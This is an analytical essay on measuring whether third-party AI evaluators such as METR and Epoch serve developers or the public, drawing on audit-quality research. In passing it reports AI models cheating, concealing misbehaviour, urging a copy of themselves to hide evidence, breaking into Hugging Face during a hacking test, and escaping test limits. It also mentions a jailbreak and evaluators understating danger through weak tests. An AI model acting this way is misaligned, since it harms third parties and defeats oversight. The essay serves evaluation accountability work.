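The range was too wide for METR to show that Anthropic was wrong to put the factor slightly below two. The assessment also describes October rather than July, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the speed-up. This evidence could not support a word much stronger than "plausible". Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, but she was giving a personal opinion and had not seen the unredacted report.

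Anthropic's own position changed within days. In the week of METR's review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to state that it had met the threshold. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Anthropic explained that the amendment reflected its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than observations of current ones.

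### Epoch AI's score for OpenAI's o3

Contradictions are easier to check when they involve numbers. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that had built the test with OpenAI's funding, published its own result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), which was about 10% (Dataconomy, 2025).

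The two organisations had run different tests. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the higher score came from "aggressive" settings, which let the model use much more computing power on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's score was for an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer set of 290. It also says that the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, reported that the public version was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested.

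By a rough calculation, the choice of problems accounts for less than two-thirds of the drop from 25% to 10%, even on the extreme assumption that the model solved none of the 110 new problems. OpenAI's score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 were solved. If the larger set included all 180 and the model solved only the same 45, its score would be 45/290, or 15.5%. Luck is not a good explanation either, since the gap is about four times its standard error. Much of the rest of the drop most likely came from the change of model and the smaller computing budget.

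Epoch showed that people using the released model should not expect the performance OpenAI had reported, which is what most of them would have wanted to know. It did not show that OpenAI had invented its score, and Dataconomy notes that OpenAI's own December results also included a lower figure. The headline score was still 2.5 times what Epoch measured on the released model, and Epoch published this even though OpenAI had paid for the test.

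### Criticising the evidence but accepting the conclusion

METR's May verdict could reflect exactly what METR believed, or it could have been a way to look strict without harming Anthropic.

The first reading makes sense logically. Suppose that after reading only the developer's report, an evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that the risk is very low, which is odds of 2 to 3. It then sees test results that are six times as likely if the risk is very low as if it isn't, which raises the odds to 12 to 3, or 80%. The evaluator now accepts the conclusion, though the developer's argument is as weak as before.

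But this verdict also cost Anthropic very little. Opus 4.6 was already in public use by May, so no release depended on METR's answer.

Some details favour the honest reading. METR volunteered that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, which an evaluator trying to protect Anthropic would surely have left out. METR had also asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators of AI progress. The August report contained at least one, which METR used to calculate the 1.97. Anthropic might have included it anyway, but evaluators who only want to look strict don't usually ask for data that could strengthen their next criticism.

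Outside evidence has also moved METR's view in both directions. In March and May, evidence from after the model's release made METR more willing to accept Anthropic's conclusions. In November, private data helped lead METR to a less favourable view than the public report gave. The suspicious reading would be much stronger if extra evidence had only ever helped Anthropic.

The honest reading seems better supported, but it doesn't rule out a subtler bias. An evaluator could seek further evidence only when it was about to reject a developer's conclusion, and stop once it found enough to agree. Everything it published would be true, but it would reject too few conclusions. Before reading the developer's report, it could guard against this by listing the other evidence it intended to consider.

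### Disagreements that disappear before publication

Evaluators usually show developers their drafts, which lets developers correct factual errors and point out material that would be dangerous to publish. But this review can also remove disagreements from the public record.

Suppose an evaluator disputes ten claims in a draft risk report. The developer corrects six of them and shows the evaluator new data on two others, which convinces the evaluator that it was mistaken. The developer objects strongly to the criticism of a ninth, and the evaluator drops it to avoid conflict. The published review contains only the tenth disagreement. The six corrections are a success for the evaluator, and the two withdrawals are ordinary learning. Only the dropped ninth criticism is evidence of disloyalty, but a reader of the review can't distinguish it from the other eight or even know that it existed.

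An evaluator can solve most of this problem by publishing both versions of its review, as METR (2026) did in March for Anthropic's sabotage report. Each version has an appendix on how the two differ, so if METR dropped a criticism, readers can see whether Anthropic had first changed the relevant text. The two versions don't show comments METR made before writing the first one.

A public report can also be too general to contradict any particular developer. METR's pilot with four companies produced private reports and public findings about the whole industry. If METR disputed one company's account of its safeguards in the private reports, the public findings would not show it.

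Developers can also make a disagreement disappear by changing their position shortly before the evaluator publishes. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic's August report about the threshold, but its verdict was close to the position in the investor filing from the same week. An evaluator's verdict should be compared with the document it was reviewing, because otherwise a developer could erase any disagreement it saw coming.

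### Scoring direction, size and vindication

Whether a divergence favors the developer depends on what the developer wanted people to believe. A developer selling a model wants its test scores to look high, so Epoch's lower score was unwelcome to OpenAI. A developer arguing that a model is safe usually wants its dangerous abilities to look limited, so a higher estimate is unwelcome. The same finding can be both welcome and unwelcome. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. News that the company was progressing twice as fast as a year earlier was alarming for safety reasons, but some investors may have liked it. A scorer should record the effects on the safety claim and on the business separately.

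One critique can also contain points with different implications for a developer's models. In a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk complained that Anthropic had provided very little evidence against imminent, dramatic acceleration. He also suspected that its staff's estimates of their own speed-up were inflated. The first point makes Anthropic's models look less safe, and the second makes them look less powerful.

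The size of a numerical disagreement should be judged against the uncertainty in the numbers. Epoch's 15-point gap was several times the sampling error, while the gap between Anthropic's "not yet 2" and METR's "about 2" was far smaller than METR's own range. For disagreements about thresholds or conclusions, the best measure is whether accepting the evaluator's view would have changed what the developer had to do.

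Vindication means that later evidence supports one side. The cases above score as follows:

| Divergence | Effect on the developer's claim | Size | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch on o3, April 2025 | Made the model look less capable | Large | ARC Prize confirmed that the released model was different |
| METR on Anthropic's evidence, May 2026 | Weakened the case for safety | Moderate | None that would settle it |
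| METR on Anthropic's wording, November 2026 | Made the speed-up look slightly larger | Very small | None needed, since both accepted the same figures |
| METR on the threshold, November 2026 | Weakened the claim to be below the limit | Potentially large | Partial support from Anthropic's filing of 10 November |

The support in the last row is only partial because METR judged the models of 15 July, while Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of models it expected to build. Anthropic could therefore be right about November even if METR was wrong about July. Also, later events can hardly prove an evaluator wrong if it writes only that something is "plausible".

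If developers and evaluators stated probabilities, it would be easier to score which of them was right. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a developer gives a 20% chance that its model has crossed a threshold and the evaluator gives 60%. If the model has crossed it, the developer scores 0.64 and the evaluator 0.16. If it hasn't, the developer scores 0.04 and the evaluator 0.36.

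This method, in which lower scores are better, discourages evaluators from exaggerating or hiding their disagreement with the developer. An evaluator that privately believes 20% expects a score of 0.16 if it publishes 20%, but 0.32 if it publishes 60% to attract attention. One that believes 60% expects 0.24 if it publishes 60%, but 0.40 if it agrees with the developer's 20%. The method works only if somebody eventually establishes whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it takes many such forecasts for luck to average out.

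### Cheap and staged disagreement

An evaluator might contradict developers constantly because conflict attracts journalists and donors. The Associated Press covered METR's November assessment the day it appeared, and would probably have paid less attention to a finding that nothing had changed. An evaluator seeking publicity would tend to raise alarming disagreements that later evidence rarely supported. Alarming disagreements alone are weak evidence of this motive, though, because developers may be understating the danger.

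A better sign is whether an evaluator publishes results that contradict its own expectations. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. That makes it hard to accuse METR of looking for a conclusion it had already reached, though a surprising result can also attract publicity.

Evaluators can also disagree with developers about minor points, such as a miscounted survey answer. Counting only disagreements that would change a threshold verdict, a safeguard or a release decision removes most of these. It would also exclude some honest criticism of weak evidence, which is a reason to publish the smaller disagreements in a separate column.

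Public disagreements could also be staged. A developer could leave an obvious overstatement in its draft, let the evaluator object in public, and then correct it. The evaluator would gain a reputation for toughness and the developer one for listening. They wouldn't need an explicit agreement, since each would soon learn which disagreements the other didn't mind. A single staged dispute would look the same as a real one, though there is no evidence that any of METR's or Epoch's disagreements were staged.

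Staged disputes might be recognizable because they would mostly concern claims the developer could abandon without losing anything, and they would end quickly without delaying a product or triggering a commitment. A friendly response from the developer does not by itself show whom the evaluator serves. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but an honest developer would also react this way to a fair report.

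It is harder for a developer to stage a disagreement when its management doesn't choose what the evaluator examines. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, could have asked for an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so. If the trust chose which claims to review after Anthropic had finalised its text, management would have little chance to plant one that was easy to contradict.

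An evaluator can also leave public disagreement to individual staff members. Cotra's view of the threshold was firmer than METR's, and Kwa published his calculation as a personal opinion. Both were open about this, and an evaluator that silenced its employees would be worse. But a less scrupulous evaluator could use this arrangement to appear independent to critics while assuring the developer that its official view was milder. An evaluator's divergence rate should therefore include only statements that the organisation itself endorses.

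## Corrections, missed problems and repeat tests

Restatements were among the few audit-quality proxies that predicted both lawsuits and failed inspections. Their closest counterpart in AI evaluation is a reversal, in which later evidence shows that an evaluator's clean report was wrong. An outsider could calculate an evaluator's reversal rate as the share of its published clean reports that later evidence has overturned.

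Two other events can look like reversals. An evaluator may correct a published result, and a developer may revise its risk report after an evaluator criticises it.

| Event | What it suggests about competence | What it suggests about loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator corrects its own result | It made a mistake, and then found it or accepted it | Favourable, especially if the correction was prominent and embarrassing |
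| The developer revises its report after a review | The evaluator found something worth fixing | Mildly favourable, more so if the developer added evidence and didn't just reword its claims |
| Later evidence reverses a clean report | The tests or the access were probably inadequate | Unfavourable only if the evaluator knew about the problem or avoided looking for it |

Each of these events needs its own count, because a combined total would penalise an evaluator for admitting its own mistakes and for persuading developers to fix theirs.

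### METR's correction of its time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. To calculate it, METR gives a model a large set of software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%, so a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose length equals its horizon.

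METR (2026) explained in March that its software had been fitting this curve wrongly. A penalty on large values of β made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR lists the correction among the dated updates on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the scores. The entry for 3 March is one sentence long and doesn't give the size of the change, but METR published the full explanation 17 days later. The page also links to the code and raw data.

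This is modest evidence in METR's favour. The error had made AI progress look slightly more dramatic, and an evaluator that cared mainly about attention might not have corrected it. But developers who want their models to seem safe would have had little reason to object to the lower scores.

The correction was also small compared with the ordinary uncertainty in these estimates, whose confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours after the fix. METR found that leaving out the tasks it had made public would reduce this to just over seven hours. If the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen to nine hours, even though it would have performed better. A 20% correction should therefore count for much less than one that changed a verdict about safety.

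Evaluators also change their methods, which can make a correction hard to see. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, removing 15 old tasks and updating 53. It kept the earlier scores on its website under a separate version number, so readers can compare them with the new ones. An evaluator that replaced its old scores could hide an embarrassing mistake by correcting it as part of a general improvement.

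A record without corrections can mean that nobody was able to check the work. METR publishes much of its data, which allowed an outside analyst to reanalyse it in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The analyst estimated that time horizons double about every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure, but argued that the data fit several patterns of growth and that METR's horizons for 80% reliability were off by a factor of about ten. The analyst lacked some of the raw data on human completion times, and so probably understated the uncertainty.

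Some evaluators have reported failures in how they ran their tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 led the UK institute to discover that its hacking tests had reached real targets. OpenAI also reported that two outside testing partners had found its models going beyond the intended limits of their tests.

At the end of August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its past evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised more detail. It also admitted that someone had stolen one of its access keys and used about $600,000 of free model credits over three weeks. METR showed the post to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes. The admission was embarrassing, but METR also had to reassure the companies that trust it with confidential information.

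Searching old evaluations for mistakes is a good sign even if the search finds none. An evaluator that never checks its old work will have fewer corrections to publish, so outsiders should record which evaluators check and how thoroughly.

### What two versions of a review reveal

If a developer revises its report after a review, readers need to know what the evaluator originally objected to. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 provide an unusually full record. According to the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic shared its draft on 11 February 2026, and METR followed up on more than two dozen points. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March.

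In response to the revisions, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, leaving six significant and nine minor. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic's argument against the model having dangerous goals relied too heavily on the assumption that such goals would come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR thought they could also arise in other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic should state more clearly what abilities sabotage would require, ideally as testable claims.

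METR listed every issue it dropped, so readers can compare each one with Anthropic's published text and see whether the criticism survived elsewhere. For example, METR dropped the issue that the model often makes excuses for incomplete work, but still included this behaviour among its examples of misaligned actions. It also still criticised Anthropic for making few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete.

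Readers can learn less about changes that followed private correspondence. METR originally gave a rating of "significant" to the lack of information about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded power-seeking. It lowered the rating to "minor" after Anthropic privately supplied more results, although Anthropic's automated scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Outsiders can't fully judge whether the change was justified.

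Private information did not always improve METR's opinion of the report. Anthropic told METR that one experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR wrote that the only redaction was to reword one minor issue so that it revealed less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR also promised to update its review if Anthropic's final public report contained changes that materially affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a developer could get approval for one text and publish another.

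The revisions suggest that METR's criticism was useful, but they are weaker evidence about whom METR serves, because a developer may be glad to have an evaluator find unclear passages before critics do. Revisions are stronger evidence if the developer had to run a new test, disclose an awkward result or abandon a claim.

### What evaluators had said before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release. The prototype led the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

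METR had published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. It reported a record rate of cheating and warned that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI had shared with METR, the model had tried to make another copy of itself hide evidence. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, OpenAI also disclosed that it was treating the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity.

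METR had also considered the wider risk in its Frontier Risk Report in May, concluding that AI agents inside leading companies, including OpenAI, could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make these deployments very hard to stop, but it expected them to become considerably harder to stop in the following months. The July incident may not fit this definition, since OpenAI had started the agents deliberately, but the warning was clearly relevant.

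In the June evaluation, METR called the discovery of so much open misbehaviour "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment. It reasoned in part that OpenAI's extensive monitoring had already revealed relevant incidents. That assessment looks worse in hindsight, because Forlini reported that in July OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

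The incident exposes a weakness in the reasoning behind METR's judgment but does not refute the judgment itself, which concerned worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. If monitoring catches 20 incidents, the total may be 20 or 200, so the number caught is poor evidence of the share caught. The adverse-finding rate has the same problem.

METR's optimism benefited OpenAI, whose communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to their review. It also warned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight, and that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved less visibly, because those models could have learned to evade detection. An evaluator trying to protect OpenAI would have had little reason to add these warnings, so an honest misjudgment seems more likely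 than favouritism, though wanting good relations can also make an optimistic interpretation more attractive.

An outsider should score this as a partial reversal of one judgment, not as a failure of the whole evaluation, because METR had tested only one of the two models. The other model led the break-in.

### Why reversals are hard to count

Serious incidents are rare, so a bad evaluator can easily have a clean record. In the earlier example, evaluator A left a problem hidden in 35% of its engagements and evaluator B in 5%. If each hidden problem has a 10% chance of being discovered, then over 12 engagements A has about a 65% chance of no reversals and B about a 94% chance. A clean record would be only 1.4 times as likely for B as for A.

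A reversal would be more informative, because A is about six times as likely as B to have at least one. But A never found 20 of its 35 hidden problems and withheld the other 15. So if later evidence showed that one of A's clean reports was wrong, weak tests would be a more likely explanation than disloyalty.

New models also replace old ones so quickly that many problems may never have time to surface. METR added a score for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 and one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by early May its page listed Opus 4.7 as a recent model without a score. If a hidden problem has a 10% chance of surfacing in a year of heavy use, it has only about a 2.6% chance in three months. Faster releases alone would therefore lower an evaluator's reversal rate. Dividing the number of reversals by the total time the evaluated models were in use would correct for this.

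No general rule requires anyone to announce that an old evaluation was wrong, and neither the evaluator nor the developer has much reason to volunteer it. The evidence may also become unavailable. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't easily tell now whether a better evaluation would have caught the problem.

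An outsider can still list the reports in which an evaluator found no problems, and record the claim, the model version, the date and any later evidence against the claim. The list should also include whether the evaluator publicly acknowledged that evidence.

### The Gujarat experiment

Repeat tests can reveal problems before they cause a disaster. The best evidence that such tests can expose and reduce false reporting comes from pollution audits in India. From 1996, the state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The plants chose and paid these auditors, and the regulator rarely checked their work.

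Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a reformed audit system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to the new system for two years, while the other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, from a central fund. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which often didn't cover the cost of taking the measurements. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which plants the colleges would visit. In the second year, the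 researchers also paid more accurate auditors higher fees.

Near the end, the colleges repeated the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning them. About 56% of the colleges' readings were within the legal limits, compared with about 84% of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues concluded that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

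The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, ordinary auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the back-checks found 59%.

The auditors had most likely invented many of their readings, because those readings clustered just under the limit and the back-checks did not. Honest readings might also cluster there if plants cleaned their emissions only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit where most plants could just meet it. But in either case the back-checks would have clustered there too.

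The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about five. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to learn the truth.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the firms still reported more pollution under the reformed one. Their honesty therefore depended heavily on the arrangement, not just on the firm. An AI evaluator could likewise be candid in one engagement and timid in another.

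The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show the separate effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks. They did find non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped, and they thought the parts reinforced one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, the auditors would have had a reason to be lenient even with back-checks.

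### Repeating an AI evaluation

The AI equivalent of a back-check is a second evaluator repeating a test before seeing the original results. If someone other than the developer and the first evaluator chose a random fifth of engagements to repeat, nobody would know in advance which results would be checked.

This could greatly strengthen the deterrent. With the 2% chance of exposure in the earlier example, the loss from exposure had to be more than fifty times the gain from keeping quiet to keep an evaluator honest. If the chance rose to 20%, a loss of more than five times the gain would be enough, provided that the repeat test reliably exposes a false result.

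Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed a dangerous task in 20% of 200 attempts, while a second evaluator finds 35% in another 200. If all the attempts are independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. With only 50 attempts each, it would arise about 9% of the time.

Real attempts are less independent than that. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. Repeating one task many times therefore gives much less information than trying many different tasks.

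One discrepancy can have an innocent cause, so the direction of the differences over many repeat tests is more revealing. If the first evaluator were unbiased, the second would have only about a 1% chance of finding greater danger in at least nine of ten repeats. Even then, the cause might be the first evaluator's weaker methods rather than a wish to please the developer.

A fair repeat test requires the same model version, tasks, agent software and computing budget, as the dispute over o3's mathematics score showed. The evaluators must also agree on the scoring rules beforehand. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating that two honest evaluators could have published very different scores from the same data.

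Different tests of the same model can support one another, but they are not repeat tests. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, concluded in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the earlier GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe vulnerabilities GPT-5.6 Sol found. That is compatible with METR's judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research skills, but neither evaluator checked the other's measurements.

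A repeat test can also check whether a developer has fixed a problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method that got round GPT-5.5's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, but Transformer complained that the public still did not know whether the safeguards were good enough. AISI could try the same jailbreak on the new version and publish whether it still worked. It could also spend another six hours looking for a new jailbreak.

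Outsiders can recalculate METR's time horizons from the published data, but they cannot repeat most of the tests, because METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private. It has good reason to, since developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. A second evaluator could repeat the tests if METR shared the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

### Looking for scores just under a danger threshold

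Developers' danger thresholds could be used in the same way as Gujarat's pollution limits. An outsider would divide each published score by the relevant threshold, so that a model exactly at the threshold scores 1. If evaluators report honestly and nothing else affects the scores near the threshold, about as many scores should fall just below 1 as just above it. Suppose 12 scores fell within 10% of their thresholds and ten were below. A split at least that favourable to developers would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

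Clustering alone would not prove that an evaluator had altered its scores. A developer might keep working on a model until it scored below the threshold, delay any model that scored above it, or set the threshold slightly above its latest model's score. As in Gujarat, repeat tests would help to distinguish these explanations. The evaluators should therefore start by repeating the tests that produced scores just below the threshold.

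The two tests need different data:

| Test | Data it needs | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Independent repeat | The same model version, tasks, software, budget and scoring rules, and a second evaluator that has not seen the results | METR's analysis code and raw data, but only about 15% of its tasks |
| Clustering | Dozens of scores, each with a numerical threshold that the developer set before the test | A few near-misses, because developers describe many thresholds in words |

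In one near-miss, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 for Anthropic, against a threshold of 2. A single score this close to the threshold proves nothing. This one is also based on Anthropic's own data, so it would reveal little about an evaluator even as part of a larger set of scores.

Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a result can move to the safe side of a threshold. Anthropic reported that none of 16 participants thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But METR pointed out that three had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, though it rated this only a minor issue.

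Some of the five may have misunderstood the question, in which case asking again was reasonable. But if Anthropic followed up only with people who had said yes, it could correct a mistaken yes but not a mistaken no. Following up with a random sample of all 16 would have been fairer. An evaluator that rechecks only alarming scores introduces the same bias, even if every correction it makes is justified.

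### Silent edits, vague claims and weak tests

An evaluator can hide corrections by editing a web page without telling anyone. Outsiders can catch some of these edits by comparing archived copies, but a permanent public list of changes is better. Each entry should give the old result, the new result and the reason for the change. METR's entry of 3 March lacked both results, although its later post supplied much of the missing detail. Evaluators could pad such a list with trivial corrections to look candid, so corrections that affect a conclusion should have their own column.

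Writing a vague conclusion is a safer way for an evaluator to avoid a public correction than silently editing a report, because nobody can show that the conclusion needs correcting. If an evaluator writes that a model is "unlikely to pose substantial additional risk", almost any later event short of a catastrophe is compatible with the claim. METR's forecast about rogue deployments uses the terms "small" and "highly robust", so people could also disagree about whether a particular incident contradicts it.

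METR made the same criticism of Anthropic in March, objecting that the company never gave even a rough idea of how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before Anthropic would suspect dangerous goals. Outsiders can also hold evaluators to this standard by checking how often an evaluator says what result would prove its main conclusions wrong. "The model will fail at least nine of these ten tasks when another team tests it next month" is much easier to check than "the model has limited autonomy".

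Requiring evaluators to make only precise claims might stop them from mentioning dangers they cannot measure, even though vague warnings can be useful. It is more concerning when an evaluator is precise about minor results but vague about whether the model is safe.

A weak effort to draw out a model's abilities is the hardest kind of gaming to detect. An evaluator can use poor agent software, allow too little computing power or give up after a few attempts, and then truthfully report a low score. An exact repeat would produce the same low score and seem to confirm it. This differs greatly from Gujarat, where the colleges used the same equipment as the auditors to measure pollution, and the amount of pollution present did not depend on the tester's effort.

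A repeat test should therefore have two parts. The second evaluator would follow the original method exactly, to check that the original evaluator reported its results accurately, and then use the best methods it could find. If the original method again gave a score of 20% but the best methods gave 60%, the original report was accurate but badly understated the danger.

Readers can sometimes spot a weak effort without a repeat test if the evaluator publishes how the score changed as the model got more time or computing power. Suppose the score rose from 10% to 20% to 30% as the budget doubled twice, and the evaluator stopped there. The final figure is only a lower limit on what the model can do, and an evaluator that presents it as the model's full ability is either careless or favoring the developer.

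## Payment, access and what follows an unfavourable report

An evaluator that relies on a developer has a motive to run weak tests and write vague conclusions, though carelessness can also produce them. Outsiders can see part of that reliance in who pays the evaluator, what else it receives, and what happens after it publishes something the developer dislikes.

### Fee dependence and free resources

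Fee dependence is one client's share of an evaluator's revenue. If an evaluator earns $10 million a year and $1 million of it comes from one developer, its fee dependence on that developer is 10%. The higher the share, the more the evaluator loses if the client leaves.

At a large firm, a client's share of total revenue can understate the pressure on the staff who evaluate that client. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Enron was the biggest client of Andersen's Houston office, which did the audit, so the people responsible for the opinion had much more to lose than the firm-wide figure suggests.

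Fee dependence also omits anything the evaluator gets free. If the evaluator in the example also received computing credits and office space worth $2.5 million from the same developer, it would depend on that developer for $3.5 million out of $12.5 million, or 28%. METR takes no fees, so its fee dependence on every developer is zero. But the free credits it receives are clearly worth a lot, since a thief who stole one of its access keys used about $600,000 of them in three weeks.

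Access to an unreleased model has no market price, because only the developer can supply it. A better measure of dependence would be the share of an evaluator's planned work that would stop if the developer withdrew everything it provides. An evaluator that needs one developer's private models for six of its next ten projects depends on that developer for 60% of its work, even if the developer pays it nothing. Office space is cheap to replace, but an evaluator working in the developer's building sees the people it is judging every day and may have to do its analysis on the developer's machines.

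Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish the power to design an evaluation from control of the resources it runs on, such as computing power, data, funding and model access. They say an evaluator controls a resource only if whoever supplies it can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. By that rule, an evaluator controls a grant from a charity but only partly controls free credits from a provider.

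They applied this scheme to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint tests by ten government institutes. Evaluators who designed the work but didn't control the resources had at most partial independence. In one joint test, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows that it ran the models.

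The finding is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues define independence to include being able to keep testing without risking one's resources. None of their cases is a private evaluator working with a leading developer, but the distinction applies well to METR, which chooses many of its own questions and needs developers' models to answer some of them.

### What evaluators and developers disclose

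OpenAI has promised never to make an assessor's pay, whether in money or free model use, depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, but it covers only the current engagement. A developer can keep such a promise and still never rehire an assessor whose report was unfavourable.

METR refuses even donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It has accepted free tokens (units of model use) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but has not given their total value. Its conflict-of-interest policy requires it to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) says that METR staff must ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

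Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, provides the most precise figures. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies themselves gave it nothing, so its fee dependence was zero even though developers' employees supplied 38% of its revenue.

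Those donations make Transluce's current work at OpenAI harder to interpret. Any influence the donors have would push Transluce to be harsher on OpenAI and more lenient on Anthropic. A severe report on Anthropic would therefore be stronger evidence that Transluce serves the public than an equally severe report on OpenAI. Transluce's policy prohibits funding that gives a donor editorial control, and requires it to disclose relevant funding from a developer's competitors alongside its results.

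In October 2026, Anthropic set out criteria under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Four weeks earlier, it had announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would fund the evaluations directly, while acknowledging that pooled or government money would be better; neither source exists yet.

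Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. By that measure, Accenture easily meets Anthropic's criteria. But Faculty, the Accenture business leading the evaluations, could depend on Anthropic as heavily as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron. Accenture also has reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic because it uses Anthropic's product widely.

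*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) develops the pooled alternative in some detail. It proposed that each leading company pay about 0.05% of its AI capital spending, roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time, into a common fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, much as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution auditors. This would largely solve the problem of fees but not, by itself, the problem of access, because a developer could still decide how much the assessor was allowed to see.

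### Late disclosure at Epoch AI

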